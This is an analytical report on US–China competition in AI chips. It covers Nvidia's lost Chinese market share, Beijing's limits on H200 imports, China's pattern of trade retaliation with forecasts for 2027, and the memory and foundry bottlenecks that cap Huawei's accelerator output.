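The research firm IDC estimated that Chinese companies supplied about 30 per cent of the accelerators shipped in China in 2024 and about 41 per cent in 2025. Nvidia still had about 55 per cent in 2025. Nvidia itself describes a much steeper fall, from 95 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2022 to zero by November 2025, according to Free Malaysia Today.

IDC's figures cover all of 2025, including the months before the H20 ban, while Nvidia's figure describes its position late in the year. IDC also probably counts weaker cards that Nvidia leaves out. Nvidia's figure also helped Huang, who was trying to persuade Washington that the controls were handing the market to Chinese rivals.

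Chinese chipmakers' share in 2026 is probably well over half, given how few H200s have entered the country. James concluded in August that they had cornered the market. But two governments were keeping out their main competitor, so their share is a poor guide to what customers would choose.

Some Chinese chipmakers have gained a great deal of business. Cambricon's revenue in the first half of 2025 was more than 40 times its level a year earlier. Most of that growth came before Beijing discouraged purchases of the H20, so American export controls explain much of it. The Chinese guidance has made the demand more secure. Without it, Cambricon's customers could have gone back to Nvidia as soon as Washington relaxed its rules, and Cambricon would have had less reason to order more production.

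### What the refusal costs China

The policy slows Chinese AI companies down and raises their expenses. Training a model at the 10^26-operation threshold in China's October 2026 draft would take about 290 days on 10,000 H200s. If Beijing let a company bring in the full 100,000 that Washington allows, training would take about a month, assuming the larger cluster ran as efficiently. Companies also have older Nvidia chips, Chinese chips and rented computing power abroad, so the delay is shorter than this comparison suggests. But even a few months' delay matters when competitors release new models several times a year.

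Scarcity has also raised prices. According to one Reuters source, by the end of October 2026 sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. At that price, 10,000 H200s would cost 7.5 billion yuan, about 5 billion more than a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the United States does not allow into China, cost more than 20 million yuan. These are prices on the unofficial market, and companies with import licences presumably pay less.

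Some companies are trying to make do with weaker Nvidia products. BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026), another Reuters report, describes orders from the three companies for more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500 cards at about $11,400 each. Nvidia designed the card for powerful desktop computers, but it is among the strongest products that Chinese customers can still buy from the company. Orders from all Chinese customers totaled more than 6 million cards, while Nvidia reportedly expected to make no more than 3 million for the whole world in 2027.

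These orders exaggerate demand somewhat. One source told Reuters that Nvidia had warned its partners they might receive only 5 to 10 per cent of what they requested, which gives buyers reason to ask for more than they need. Still, three of China's largest technology companies would be unlikely to order so many desktop cards if they could get enough suitable chips at home. Beijing may also not admit the cards in such numbers, since it reportedly told companies to stop buying the similar RTX Pro 6000D.

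Free Malaysia Today notes that companies switching to Chinese chips also have to rework their software, which developers have been reluctant to do even when the Chinese product is comparable. Chinese foundries are short of advanced manufacturing capacity, so a company that gives up Nvidia's chips may have to wait for replacements.

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could avoid much of this by renting American chips abroad. The US remote access rule now restricts those rentals, so refusing H200s at home hurts them more.

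### Self-sufficiency or bargaining

Beijing may be trying to replace American chips whatever Washington does, or it may be holding out for better ones. If Washington made a better offer, Beijing would buy more if it were bargaining but would go on refusing if it were set on self-sufficiency.

The Financial Times's reporting is consistent with two explanations for China's refusal to buy Nvidia's H20 chip. The newspaper reported that Chinese officials took offence when the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said the United States was not selling China even its third-best chips, which suggests that they wanted better ones. But it also reported that regulators had concluded that Chinese chips were now about as good as those Nvidia could sell in China, in which case they had little reason to import more of Nvidia's.

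The H200 is a better test of whether Beijing was only holding out for stronger chips, because its total processing performance is nearly seven times the H20's. Beijing delayed the first deliveries for eight months and then allowed only small numbers, which suggests that it wanted self-sufficiency too. The guidance on state-funded data centres also points towards self-sufficiency, since it came to light just as the two governments were easing their trade dispute. So does the Micron decision, which Beijing kept in place long after it was useful as an immediate reply to the 2022 controls.

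Yet Beijing has let in some H200s, so it does not put self-sufficiency above everything else. It seems to be reserving inference for Chinese chips, which can already do much of that work, and importing some American ones for training, where they are hardest to replace. If so, imports should shrink as Chinese chips improve.

In trade talks, Beijing may want other concessions more than access to Nvidia's chips. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had asked Washington to relax its controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) as part of a trade deal. Huawei and other Chinese designers need HBM for their own accelerators, so relaxing the controls would help China replace Nvidia. The antitrust cases were also useful in negotiations, and Beijing could drop them without letting in any more chips.

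This explanation does not easily account for why companies that train large models are paying three times last year's price for H200s, which suggests that Beijing is rationing the chip more tightly than their needs would justify. Officials may care more about guaranteeing orders for Chinese chipmakers than about faster training, or they may be withholding approvals as leverage in the next round of talks. If the United States offered Blackwell chips and Beijing limited those to small training quotas too, it would be hard to argue that Beijing had been waiting for a better chip.

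## How likely China is to retaliate, and in what form

Since December 2024, China has responded to most major foreign trade restrictions, usually within two weeks. It rarely copies the original measure, and under the trade truce it has held back its strongest responses. So far it has responded only verbally to the November 2026 US remote access rule. In 2027, China will most likely keep limiting purchases of American chips and cutting off exports to named foreign companies. It is least likely to ban exports of its own AI accelerators.

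### The record since December 2024

Most of the 2025 dates below come from Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert*, a translation of an essay by Cui Fan, the trade professor who later defended the October 2026 draft. A response counts as "in kind" if it uses the same type of measure against a similar target.

| Foreign measure | China's response | Days between | In kind? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tightens chip controls, 2 December 2024 | Bans exports of gallium, germanium, antimony and superhard materials to the US | 1 | Partly |
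| US adds a 10% tariff, 4 February 2025 | Tariffs, licences for five metals, two companies listed | 0 | Partly |
| US adds another 10%, 4 March 2025 | Tariffs, 25 company listings | 0 | Partly |
| US announces a 34% "reciprocal" tariff, 2 April 2025 | 34% tariff, licences for seven rare earths | 2 | Partly |
| US warns against using Huawei's Ascend chips, 13 May 2025 | Protests | – | No action announced |
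| US lists 23 Chinese companies, 12 September 2025 | Investigations of US analogue chips and US chip policy | 1 | No |
| US extends its list to majority-owned companies, 29 September 2025 | Rare earth rules, including a similar ownership rule | 10 | Partly |
| Dutch government takes powers over Nexperia, 30 September 2025 | Blocks exports by Nexperia's Chinese unit | 4 | No |
| US port fees take effect, 14 October 2025 | Port fees on American ships | 0 | Yes |
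| Japan's prime minister speaks about a possible war over Taiwan, 7 November 2025 | Bans dual-use exports to Japanese military users | 60 | No |
| US moves to close "loopholes" in chip controls, by 4 June 2026 | Protest | – | No action announced |
| US expands its list of Chinese military companies, 8 June 2026 | Bans dual-use exports to ten US entities | 14 | Partly |
| EU sanctions 14 Chinese and Hong Kong entities, 2026 | Bans dual-use exports to 14 EU entities, 24 July | Unknown | Yes |
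| US restricts robots and inverters, then lists 43 companies over forced labour, 28 and 31 July 2026 | Drone export controls, seven listings, an import investigation | 5 | Partly |
| US remote access rule, 16 November 2026 | Threat of countermeasures | – | No action by 5 December |

China took action in 12 of the 15 episodes. China's response time is known for 11 of those, and the median is two days. Only the Japanese case took longer than two weeks, and there China was responding to a political statement rather than a trade measure.

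The table makes China's retaliation look more consistent than it is, because it leaves out many smaller US measures that drew no separate response. Cui counts about 20 new US restrictions between the Madrid talks in mid-September 2025 and China's rare earth announcement on 9 October, and China answered them in batches.

China can respond quickly because it prepares its rules in advance. A senior American official complained to the Financial Times that Beijing could not have written the October 2025 rules in two weeks, and Cui agrees. Communist Party leaders called in 2019 for Chinese laws that apply abroad. The Export Control Law followed in 2020, and the regulation of December 2024 gave MOFCOM explicit power over foreign goods with Chinese content. The American ownership rule explains only the timing of China's action in October, so MOFCOM's existing powers are a better guide to its next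 response than the details of the next American rule.

China rarely retaliates with a close copy of the measure it is answering. One exception came in July 2026, when it matched the EU's 14 listings with 14 of its own, including chip companies and universities, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities* (2026). Cui writes that China believes in reciprocity but is flexible about its form, and that it retaliates to deter further harm.

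In June 2026, the US Defense Department added 80 parent companies and 188 affiliates to its list of Chinese military companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and the memory maker CXMT, according to Shanghai Metals Market. China listed only ten US entities the same month. Global Times' *China adds 10 US entities to export control list* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this a response to the American list. The Chinese listing is more restrictive, because it cuts a company off from every dual-use item made in China, while the American one mainly stops the Pentagon from buying a company's products. The ten included MP Materials and USA Rare Earth, potential competitors of China's rare earth industry.

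China's August measures were milder. They came after the US telecoms regulator barred imports of new models of advanced robots and power inverters, and the Department of Homeland Security listed 43 Chinese companies over alleged forced labour. In response, China subjected exports of drones and their parts to strict case-by-case review, banned dealings with seven American organisations, and stopped American firms from carrying out some factory inspections for Chinese product certificates, according to Global Times' *China retaliates against latest US restrictions with a range of swift countermeasures* (2026).

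MOFCOM called these steps "generally restrained", according to Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026). That is a fair description, because the steps did not ban drone exports outright and did not cover chips or chipmaking minerals.

In August, MOFCOM also opened a national security investigation into imported office printers and copiers that run on foreign software. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* (2026) identifies it as the first of its kind in Chinese trade policy. The investigation may last 12 months and covers, among other things, whether Chinese manufacturers can meet demand. It could matter more later if MOFCOM asks the same questions about Nvidia's accelerators, which also depend on foreign software. A finding against the accelerators would turn China's mostly unpublished limits on buying American chips into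 a formal rule.

Many Chinese measures end in a negotiation. MOFCOM added 74 American entities to its control list in 2025, according to a list of that year's additions by the Han Kun lawyers 蒋, 熊 and 时. After talks with Washington, China removed 27 of them and suspended the restrictions on another 16, so more than half of the American listings were no longer in force by the end of the year.

### The trade truce and the summits of 2026

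Beijing learned from the 2025 escalation that export controls could win concessions. In April the United States raised tariffs on Chinese goods by 34 percentage points and then by another 91, and China matched each increase. The two governments cancelled the 91 points at talks in Geneva in May, but rare earths remained scarce. At the end of the month the United States told three chip design software companies to stop serving Chinese customers and paused licences for aircraft technology. Foreign media reported that the United States wanted to speed up rare earth shipments.

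The governments settled this dispute in London in June. China agreed to process export licence applications, and the United States agreed to lift several restrictions. Washington had always insisted that its export controls were a security matter and not open to negotiation. Cui thinks it probably gave way on that principle for the first time in London.

After another round of restrictions in September and October, Presidents Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October 2025. Washington suspended its ownership rule and port fees for a year. China suspended its October rare earth rules, its own port fees and the ban on exporting gallium and similar materials to the United States.

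*China weighs response to US chip curbs before Trump summit* (Stan, 2026) describes an unwritten bargain behind the truce, in which the United States refrains from new technology restrictions and China keeps exporting critical minerals. American officials complain that rare earth magnets arrive too slowly, while MOFCOM regards the American listings and chip rules of 2026 as breaches of the bargain.

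Presidents Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026, in Beijing in May, Washington in September and Shenzhen in November. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists the results of the first two meetings, including a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods, better communication about AI risks, and a Board of Trade, which first met on 13 November.

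In September, the US and China extended their trade truce by only two months, from 10 November to 10 January 2027. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they were exploring "a bigger deal as opposed to just a series of smaller things" (*US, China extend trade truce to Jan 10*, 2026). China said the extension created space for the talks (The Straits Times, *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks*, 2026). Two months later there was still no bigger deal. The Shenzhen meeting brought no tariff changes (China Briefing, *Shenzhen APEC 2026*, 2026).

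The remote access rule tested the truce three days before that meeting. On 17 November, the day after Washington announced the rule, China's foreign ministry called it "typical economic coercion" and a violation of the two sides' understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). MOFCOM was more specific, promising countermeasures should the United States "insist on going its own way", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

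Beijing could have carried out the threat simply by letting its suspension of the mineral ban expire as scheduled on 27 November. Instead, on 24 November, MOFCOM extended the suspension to 27 January. According to Xinhua's *China continues suspending part of control measures on dual-use items export* (2026), the extension also postpones stricter checks on graphite exports to the United States.

China had announced no countermeasure by 5 December, 19 days after the rule. Only its response to Japan had taken longer. The state magazine Banyuetan reported on 2 December that MOFCOM was still protesting about other matters, including an American advisory on the risks of doing business in China.

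China showed similar restraint earlier in 2026. When Washington moved to close "loopholes" in its chip controls, MOFCOM only urged it to correct its "erroneous practices" (Global Times, *China urges US to correct erroneous practices*, 2026). Since Busan, China has responded to US listings of Chinese companies by listing American ones, but it has responded to chip controls with protests. This is most likely because its strongest reply to a chip control is a mineral control, which would end the truce. Punishing a few American companies would not.

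Beijing may also be saving its response for the negotiations before 10 January. It may already be retaliating unannounced, since MOFCOM can slow down licences without publishing anything. A fall in monthly magnet and yttrium shipments to the United States could be a sign of this, but it would show up only after a delay and could have other causes.

### Why a bottleneck loses power with use

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman developed a theory of this kind of pressure in *Weaponized Interdependence* (2019). They argue that global networks of trade and finance tend to have a few hubs that carry most of the traffic. A government with legal authority over a hub can watch that traffic (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off from the hub (the "chokepoint effect"). Their examples include SWIFT, the Belgian-based system banks use to send payment instructions. The United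 States used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist financing after 2001, and in 2012 SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks under American and European pressure.

A government needs suitable laws and capable officials to use a hub on its territory selectively. China refined most of the world's rare earths for decades before it had a detailed licensing system for them. That system now gives it both the chokepoint and panopticon effects that Farrell and Newman describe. MOFCOM can refuse a licence, and because applicants must name the foreign user and the purpose, it also learns which factories depend on which materials.

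Restricting a supply that others depend on gives them a reason to develop alternatives, as Huawei's extra orders, the price guarantee for MP Materials and Nexperia's new packaging lines have shown. A threat to restrict supply is therefore most valuable when others believe it but it has rarely been carried out. China's threat to withhold minerals has been believable since April 2025, so another cut-off would add little credibility and would speed up the search for alternatives.

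But new refineries should begin to weaken China's position in late 2027 and 2028, whether or not it imposes further restrictions. Beijing may prefer to use its leverage while it can, so the restraint of November 2026 may not last. It also has a reason to seek lasting concessions now, such as looser controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM), before its threat weakens.

### A small model of the truce

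A repeated game shows why the truce holds. In each round, the United States and China each choose whether to keep the truce or restrict the other's access to something important. The numbers below are illustrative and measure how much better or worse off each side is than if both restricted access.

| | United States holds | United States restricts |
|---|---|---|
| **China holds** | 2 each | China −1, US 4 |
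| **China restricts** | China 4, US −1 | 0 each |

If there were only one round, both sides would restrict. Restricting would give China a payoff of 4 instead of 2 if the United States did not restrict, and 0 instead of −1 if it did. The same is true for the United States. Both would end up with 0, although they could have had 2 each if neither had restricted.

The prospect of further rounds can change this. Suppose that after either side restricts, both restrict from then on. Suppose also that, while both hold, there is a probability *q* after each round that the truce continues for another. The truce then lasts 1/(1 − *q*) rounds on average, and holding earns each side

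2 / (1 − *q*)

points in total. Restricting earns 4 points at once and nothing afterwards. Holding is therefore better whenever *q* is above one half. If both sides put the chance of renewal at 80 per cent, they expect five rounds and 10 points from holding, so the truce survives. At 40 per cent, holding is worth only 3.3 points, and each side does better by restricting first.

If everyone knew that the truce would end for good on 10 January, both sides would impose restrictions in the last round. Knowing this, they would have no future truce to protect in the round before, and would impose restrictions then too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round, so the truce would collapse immediately.

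Frequent deadlines give a truce more chances to fail, although a deadline is less dangerous if both sides expect to extend it. If each renewal has an 80 per cent chance of success, a truce renewed once a year has an 80 per cent chance of lasting the year. A truce renewed every two months needs six successful renewals, so its chance is 26 per cent. The September extension moved the truce from annual renewal towards renewal every two months.

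Fast retaliation weakens the incentive to restrict first. In the model, a side can restrict for a whole round before the other reacts. If instead a round lasts two months and the reply comes after a week, the side that restricts first earns its 4 points for only about an eighth of the round, so it gains half a point, compared with 2 points for holding. Neither side then has much reason to restrict before the last few days. China's quick responses in 2025 may have helped to stabilise the truce, and its silence on the remote access rule may encourage Washington to try another restriction.

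The real truce can survive some new restrictions, whereas in the model a single one ends it forever. Both sides imposed new measures in June and August 2026 but still met in September and extended the truce. They seem to tolerate restrictions on individual companies and minor products as long as the main suspensions remain in place. The remote access rule is a much larger breach than those, so China's decision to renew its own suspension suggests it puts the chance of further rounds well above one half.

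### China's reasons to restrict and to hold back

China's strongest reason to impose restrictions is to gain bargaining power, because this has worked before. Its mineral controls helped it obtain the London agreement and the truce, and cost it little in lost sales. Shanghai Metals Market estimates that the United States takes only about 10 per cent of China's monthly exports of rare earth magnets.

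China's fear of losing technology has grown as its AI has improved, and the attempted sale of the AI company Manus to Meta made that fear urgent. Since September 2026, according to CMS, the authorities have been able to impose exit bans on Chinese citizens who break technology export rules and may endanger industrial or technological security. This fear leads to permanent controls that apply to every country, and an American concession would not remove them.

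Beijing also has security reasons for its restrictions, especially those on drones and materials with military uses, and it wants to protect its own chipmakers. Cui noticed a change in July and August 2025, when Chinese officials stopped hoping that Washington would relax its controls and began to focus on chip security and protecting Chinese companies from American competition.

China earns far more from finished goods than from raw materials, so withholding chips would cost it more export revenue than withholding minerals. Restricting AI models would slow their adoption abroad and so reduce Chinese developers' influence over what foreign programmers build and how.

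Xi has also presented China as a defender of open trade. Ng notes that China, as host of the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, promoted regional integration and contrasted it with rising protectionism. A restriction that applied to every country would undermine that message. When China announced its rare earth rules in October 2025, Bessent said it was "taking on the world" and called on American allies to unite against it.

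China's dependence on foreign machines and software may be the most important restraint on Chinese retaliation. Its foundries need spare parts and servicing for their foreign equipment, and in May 2025 Washington cut off chip design software in response to pressure over minerals. Japan and the Netherlands could do similar damage by withholding parts for machines that Chinese factories already own. China can still hurt Japan and the Netherlands, as the Nexperia ban and the controls on Japan showed, but a long confrontation with all three countries would endanger the industry that Beijing most wants to build.

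These incentives favour measures that hurt a few American companies, do little harm to China and can be withdrawn in a negotiation. China's actions since Busan fit this pattern well.

### What analysts expect

Chinese and American experts disagree about whether China's past responses were proportionate. Cui defends them as restrained. In October 2025 China controlled just over 900 items, compared with more than 3,000 for the United States. China's control list named 82 entities, while the American Entity List named more than 1,100 from mainland China alone. Paul Triolo, an American technology policy analyst, also found that most of the October measures copied steps Washington had taken years earlier.

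Rush Doshi, who runs the China Strategy Initiative at the Council on Foreign Relations, called the October rules an escalation. Doshi argued that an equivalent American measure would require a licence for every chip made with American technology and sold anywhere in the world.

Cui's figures show that China had named fewer targets, while Doshi compares how far one rule reached and is largely right about that. The rare earth rule covered few products, but every advanced chip factory depends on them, so it could have affected more trade than restrictions on a long list of companies.

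Chinese commentators on the November extension emphasise restraint. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a MOFCOM think tank, told Global Times that it showed "continued goodwill and flexibility". Analysts in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) attribute the extension to timing, since the new date roughly matches the truce. Both explanations could be correct, since China gave up nothing permanent by waiting two months.

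The Han Kun lawyers regard such suspensions as adjustments of timing rather than a change of direction, and warn companies that China could bring the controls back at any moment. Hu Qimu, a Chinese professor quoted by Global Times in August, said that China now had a "more comprehensive toolkit" for responding to foreign pressure. Such a toolkit would make it easier for Beijing to retaliate without restricting minerals.

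Foreign analysts are more worried about the truce itself. Those quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) see threats to it from the American chip rules, the unfinished tariff deal and the changing politics of Washington. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told Ng that the governments would find it easier to make progress on farm trade than on AI or chip controls. A soybean deal could preserve the truce, but it would not resolve the causes of the technology dispute.

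Cui has proposed a "standstill", under which neither side would introduce new restrictions while talks continue. The two sides would then remove existing barriers by agreement and not reinstate them. The remote access rule would have breached such a standstill, as would many of China's 2026 measures. The proposal would probably suit Beijing better than Washington, because it would stop the United States from updating its chip controls as technology advances, while China's mineral licences stayed in force.

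### The forms of restriction, ranked by likelihood

The percentages below are rough judgements based on China's record and incentives. They cover calendar year 2027, and more than one of the events can happen.

| Form of restriction | Chance in 2027 |
|---|---|
| Continued limits on buying American AI chips | 95% |
| Export bans or similar penalties for more named American companies | 90% |
| Final licensing rules for AI models and chip designs | 80% |
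| A renewed ban on chipmaking minerals for the US, or a revival of the October 2025 rules | 35% |
| An order forbidding companies to comply with the US remote access rule | 20% |
| A halt to legacy or memory chip exports, aimed at one company or country | 10% |
| A ban on exports of Chinese AI accelerators | Below 5% |

Limits on buying American chips are the most likely form of retaliation because they already exist and serve Beijing's industrial policy even when relations are good. China may loosen or tighten them, but it is unlikely to abandon them while its own chipmakers need customers. Penalties for named companies are almost as likely. They have become routine, do little harm to China's own economy, and can be withdrawn later in exchange for concessions.

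China will probably adopt the licensing rules, because MOFCOM has already published a draft and collected comments on it. MOFCOM would probably still approve most AI transfers under the rules, and the chance that it blocks the open release of a leading Chinese model in 2027 is about 10 per cent.

The most important uncertainty is whether China will impose a new mineral ban. It did not impose one in November, when it had both a provocation and a convenient expiry date, which is evidence against a ban. But the truce may need several renewals in 2027, and one failed renewal would be enough to bring a ban about. The estimate covers only additional restrictions, because the existing licensing requirements will almost certainly continue regardless.

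If China ordered companies not to comply with the remote access rule, the order would be the first of its kind in this field, but Chinese law has precedents for it. In 2026 the Ministry of Justice twice forbade anyone to assist EU investigations of foreign subsidies received by Chinese companies, as CMS explains. A Shanghai court also made a Singaporean shipping company pay damages for refusing to deliver goods because of foreign sanctions. Singaporean law governed the contract, but the court held that China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law still applied.

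A Malaysian data-centre operator that cut off a Chinese customer to comply with US restrictions could face a similar claim. It would probably still comply, because it needs Nvidia's chips more than it needs any single customer. The order would therefore recover little computing power for China, and it would antagonise countries that Beijing is trying to win over.

A halt to legacy chip exports would do more damage, but Beijing would probably impose one only in a dispute over a particular company, as it did with Nexperia. Chinese memory makers are still trying to win foreign customers, so restricting their exports would be a poor way to retaliate for now. A ban on exporting AI accelerators is the least likely option because it would hurt Huawei and hardly anyone in the United States.

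### Events that would change the ranking

The truce and the suspension of the October 2025 rules both end on 10 January 2027. The suspension of the mineral ban ends 17 days later. If the talks failed, China could bring back the rare earth rules first and still hold the mineral ban in reserve. The chance of new mineral restrictions in 2027 would then rise well above half. A one-year extension would reduce it to perhaps 20 per cent. Trump and Xi could settle the matter at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

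New American chip legislation would also make retaliation more likely. Cui describes two proposals from 2025. The first, a bill, would require exported chips to contain tracking systems, which would strengthen Beijing's case that American chips are a security risk. The second, from Representative John Moolenaar, would allow exports only of chips slightly better than the best China can make, and would keep China's total computing capacity below 10 per cent of America's. Either would give Beijing further grounds for refusing to buy. China would also have less to gain by holding back, because a president can suspend a Commerce Department rule as part of a deal but cannot easily suspend a law.

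An American ban on Chinese AI models could lead China to tighten its technology controls, because Chinese developers would have fewer American users to lose. MOFCOM might then make its automatic licences harder to get. According to Global Times, Axios reported in July 2026 that the Trump administration might move towards such a ban after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3. If Washington instead relaxed its controls on HBM, Beijing would have a concession to protect, and every form of retaliation except the limits on buying American chips would become less likely.

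Events outside trade could also trigger retaliation. China's controls on Japan followed a statement about Taiwan, and a crisis over Taiwan could bring mineral and chip restrictions within days, regardless of what the two governments had agreed in January.

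## What each supply chain can produce on its own

Huawei will produce about 1.5 million AI accelerators in 2026, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing hardware. These will have less than 4 per cent of the computing power of Nvidia's output, and more than two-fifths of Huawei's share will come from chips with stockpiled or smuggled foreign memory. If the two supply chains separated completely, a shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would limit Chinese production until at least 2028. American companies could keep making accelerators but would have trouble getting some of the supporting equipment.

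### What each chain would have to replace

The times in this table are rough judgements. They assume that machines and software already in use keep working for a while, and they leave out minerals and legacy chips.

| Step | China-aligned chain would lack | US-aligned chain would lack |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Complete tools for the finest processes (3–5 years) | Little |
| Lithography | Extreme ultraviolet machines, parts for older ones (after 2030) | Little |
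| Foundries | TSMC's density and yield (after 2030) | Little |
| HBM | Volume and the latest generations (2028–2030 for volume, longer for the latest) | Little |
| Packaging | Some bonding and deposition machines (2–4 years) | Cheap ordinary packaging (1–2 years) |
| Networking | Some components | Optical modules (1–2 years) |
| Power | Little | Batteries, some transformers (2–5 years) |
| Software | CUDA and programs built on it (several years) | Little |

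Losing foreign design software would slow Chinese companies gradually. They could keep using the programs they have, but without updates these would become less useful with each new manufacturing process. Empyrean and other Chinese firms sell programs for parts of the design work, and Huawei said in 2023 that it and its partners had developed tools for chips at 14 nanometres and larger.

### Accelerator output in 2026

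Epoch AI measures output in H100-equivalents. The H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, has a total processing performance (TPP) of 15,832, the same as the H200. Huawei's latest chip, the Ascend 950, has about half that. Huawei's 1.5 million chips, many of them 950s and the rest older 910Cs, therefore add up to only 880,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia's 5.9 million chips add up to 23 million.

Google, Amazon and AMD widen the American lead. In the last quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped 2.96 million H100-equivalents, Google 976,000, AMD 226,000, Amazon 221,000 and Huawei 132,000, according to the data graphics site Voronoi. If Nvidia's share of the American total stays the same, the four American companies will ship about 34 million H100-equivalents in 2026. Epoch AI puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI compute production at about 80 per cent, which implies a Chinese total of about 1.1 million.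 In total processing performance (TPP), the Chinese total is about 17 billion, roughly 3 per cent of the American companies' 540 billion.

The other Chinese companies are growing quickly from a low base. Cambricon sold about 110,000 data-centre accelerators in 2025 and is targeting 500,000 for 2026, according to Epoch AI's chip sales data. Its main chip has about a quarter of an H100's computing power. 3DTested, a hardware site, reported that JP Morgan expected Cambricon to get only 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from SMIC in 2026. IDC estimated that Alibaba shipped about 265,000 accelerators in 2025 and Baidu about 116,000, but it counted cards without adjusting for performance.

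Epoch AI uses a different method to estimate each company's output. For Nvidia, it divides revenue from AI chips by average prices. It estimates 2.54 million Blackwell chips up to October 2025, about 15 per cent below the 3 million Nvidia announced. For Google, it starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which manages production of Google's chips. For Cambricon, it takes the number of chips sold from the company's annual report and subtracts about 7,000 small ones for use outside data centres.

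Huawei doesn't publish sales figures or revenue for its accelerators, so estimates of its output vary the most. The US Commerce Department expected China to make 200,000 AI chips in 2025. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations assumed 400,000 from Huawei alone that year, and also tried 800,000. The research firm SemiAnalysis projected 805,000, according to the technology site The Decoder.

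Some of the confusion comes from counting dies, the pieces of silicon cut from a wafer, as if they were finished chips. Huawei's 910C contains two dies. *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, a Bloomberg report in Gulf News, puts Huawei's plan for 2026 at up to 1.6 million dies, including enough for 600,000 910Cs. Estimates also differ because Huawei obtained about 2.9 million dies from TSMC in breach of export controls, and a count of chips made entirely in China would leave out accelerators that use them.

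These disagreements matter less for the comparison with Nvidia. McGuire's highest assumption for 2026 is 2 million Huawei chips, a third more than Epoch AI's estimate. Even that many chips would give Huawei only about 4 per cent of Nvidia's computing power.

### HBM and the arithmetic of a wafer

Epoch AI calculated its figure of 1.5 million Huawei chips by adding up the memory available for them. The last column below uses Epoch AI's conversion rates for each type of chip.

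| Chip | Units in 2026 | Source of memory | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Samsung HBM stockpiled before 2025, smuggled HBM | 340,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM | 40,000 |

Without foreign memory, Huawei would have produced about 500,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 per cent of Nvidia's output. The estimate of smuggled memory is the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI infers it from unusually high revenue at two distributors and calls it speculative.

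Huawei's 950PR and 950DT have the same processor but suit different work. A model first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic. It then writes the answer piece by piece and rereads its parameters from memory for each piece, so memory speed matters more. Huawei sells the 950PR, whose memory moves 1.6 terabytes a second, for the first stage. It reserves its scarce high-bandwidth memory (HBM) for the 950DT, which moves 4 terabytes a second and can also train models.

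A rough calculation for a single wafer shows why HBM limits output. A 950 needs two processor dies of about 400 square millimetres each, and about 140 of these dies fit on a wafer. TrendForce puts yields at around 20 per cent for N+3, the SMIC process that Epoch AI believes Huawei uses for this chip. The version of the 950DT that Epoch AI expects in 2026 needs four HBM stacks of eight memory dies each. Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate in *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* that 35 per cent of CXMT's HBM dies work and that 70 per cent of its stacks survive assembly. The table assumes that about 500 memory dies fit on a wafer and, as Epoch AI assumed for older Ascends, that a fifth of accelerators fail in final packaging.

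| | One processor wafer | One HBM wafer |
|---|---|---|
| Dies on the wafer | 140 | 500 |
| Working dies | 28 | 175 |
| Complete sets | 14 pairs | 15 stacks |
| Accelerators they can supply | 14 | Almost 4 |
| Accelerators after packaging losses | 11 | 3 |

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) projected that SMIC could make 60,000 advanced wafers a month in 2026. Many of those go to phone processors and other companies' accelerators, but a quarter of the capacity would be enough for about 2 million Huawei Ascend accelerators a year.

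CXMT was starting only about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025. Wang and colleagues expect 30,000 a month by the end of 2026. A wafer takes about five months to become part of a finished accelerator, so roughly 100,000 wafers will have started early enough to go into accelerators finished in 2026. If Huawei gets three-quarters of them, as Epoch AI assumes, it can make about 225,000 accelerators, close to Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 from both Chinese suppliers.

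CXMT has commercial reasons not to make more HBM. A wafer of ordinary memory yields more than three times as many bits as a wafer of HBM and earns a higher margin. The company's share prospectus does not mention an HBM project. Wang and colleagues nonetheless expect government pressure to help raise production to 55,000 wafers a month by the end of 2027 and 100,000 a month by the end of 2028.

Smuggled HBM could raise Huawei's output, but not enough to match Nvidia's. Epoch AI considers a case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM as Chinese makers supply to it in 2028. The memory would cost more than $40 billion, and Huawei's output would still be only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

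### Foundries and packaging

SMIC could become the main limit on China's AI chip output once memory is less scarce. Its older lithography machines must expose the same layer several times to print fine patterns, which takes longer and creates more defects. According to JP Morgan estimates reported by Tom's Hardware, SMIC's Ascend wafers take about eight months to become finished chips, compared with about three months for similar processes at TSMC.

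SMIC's N+3 process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre. The TSMC process for Rubin, Nvidia's newest chip generation, fits 224 million. Epoch AI expects TSMC's processes to stay about twice as dense through 2030, because Chinese companies probably won't have their own advanced lithography machines before then.

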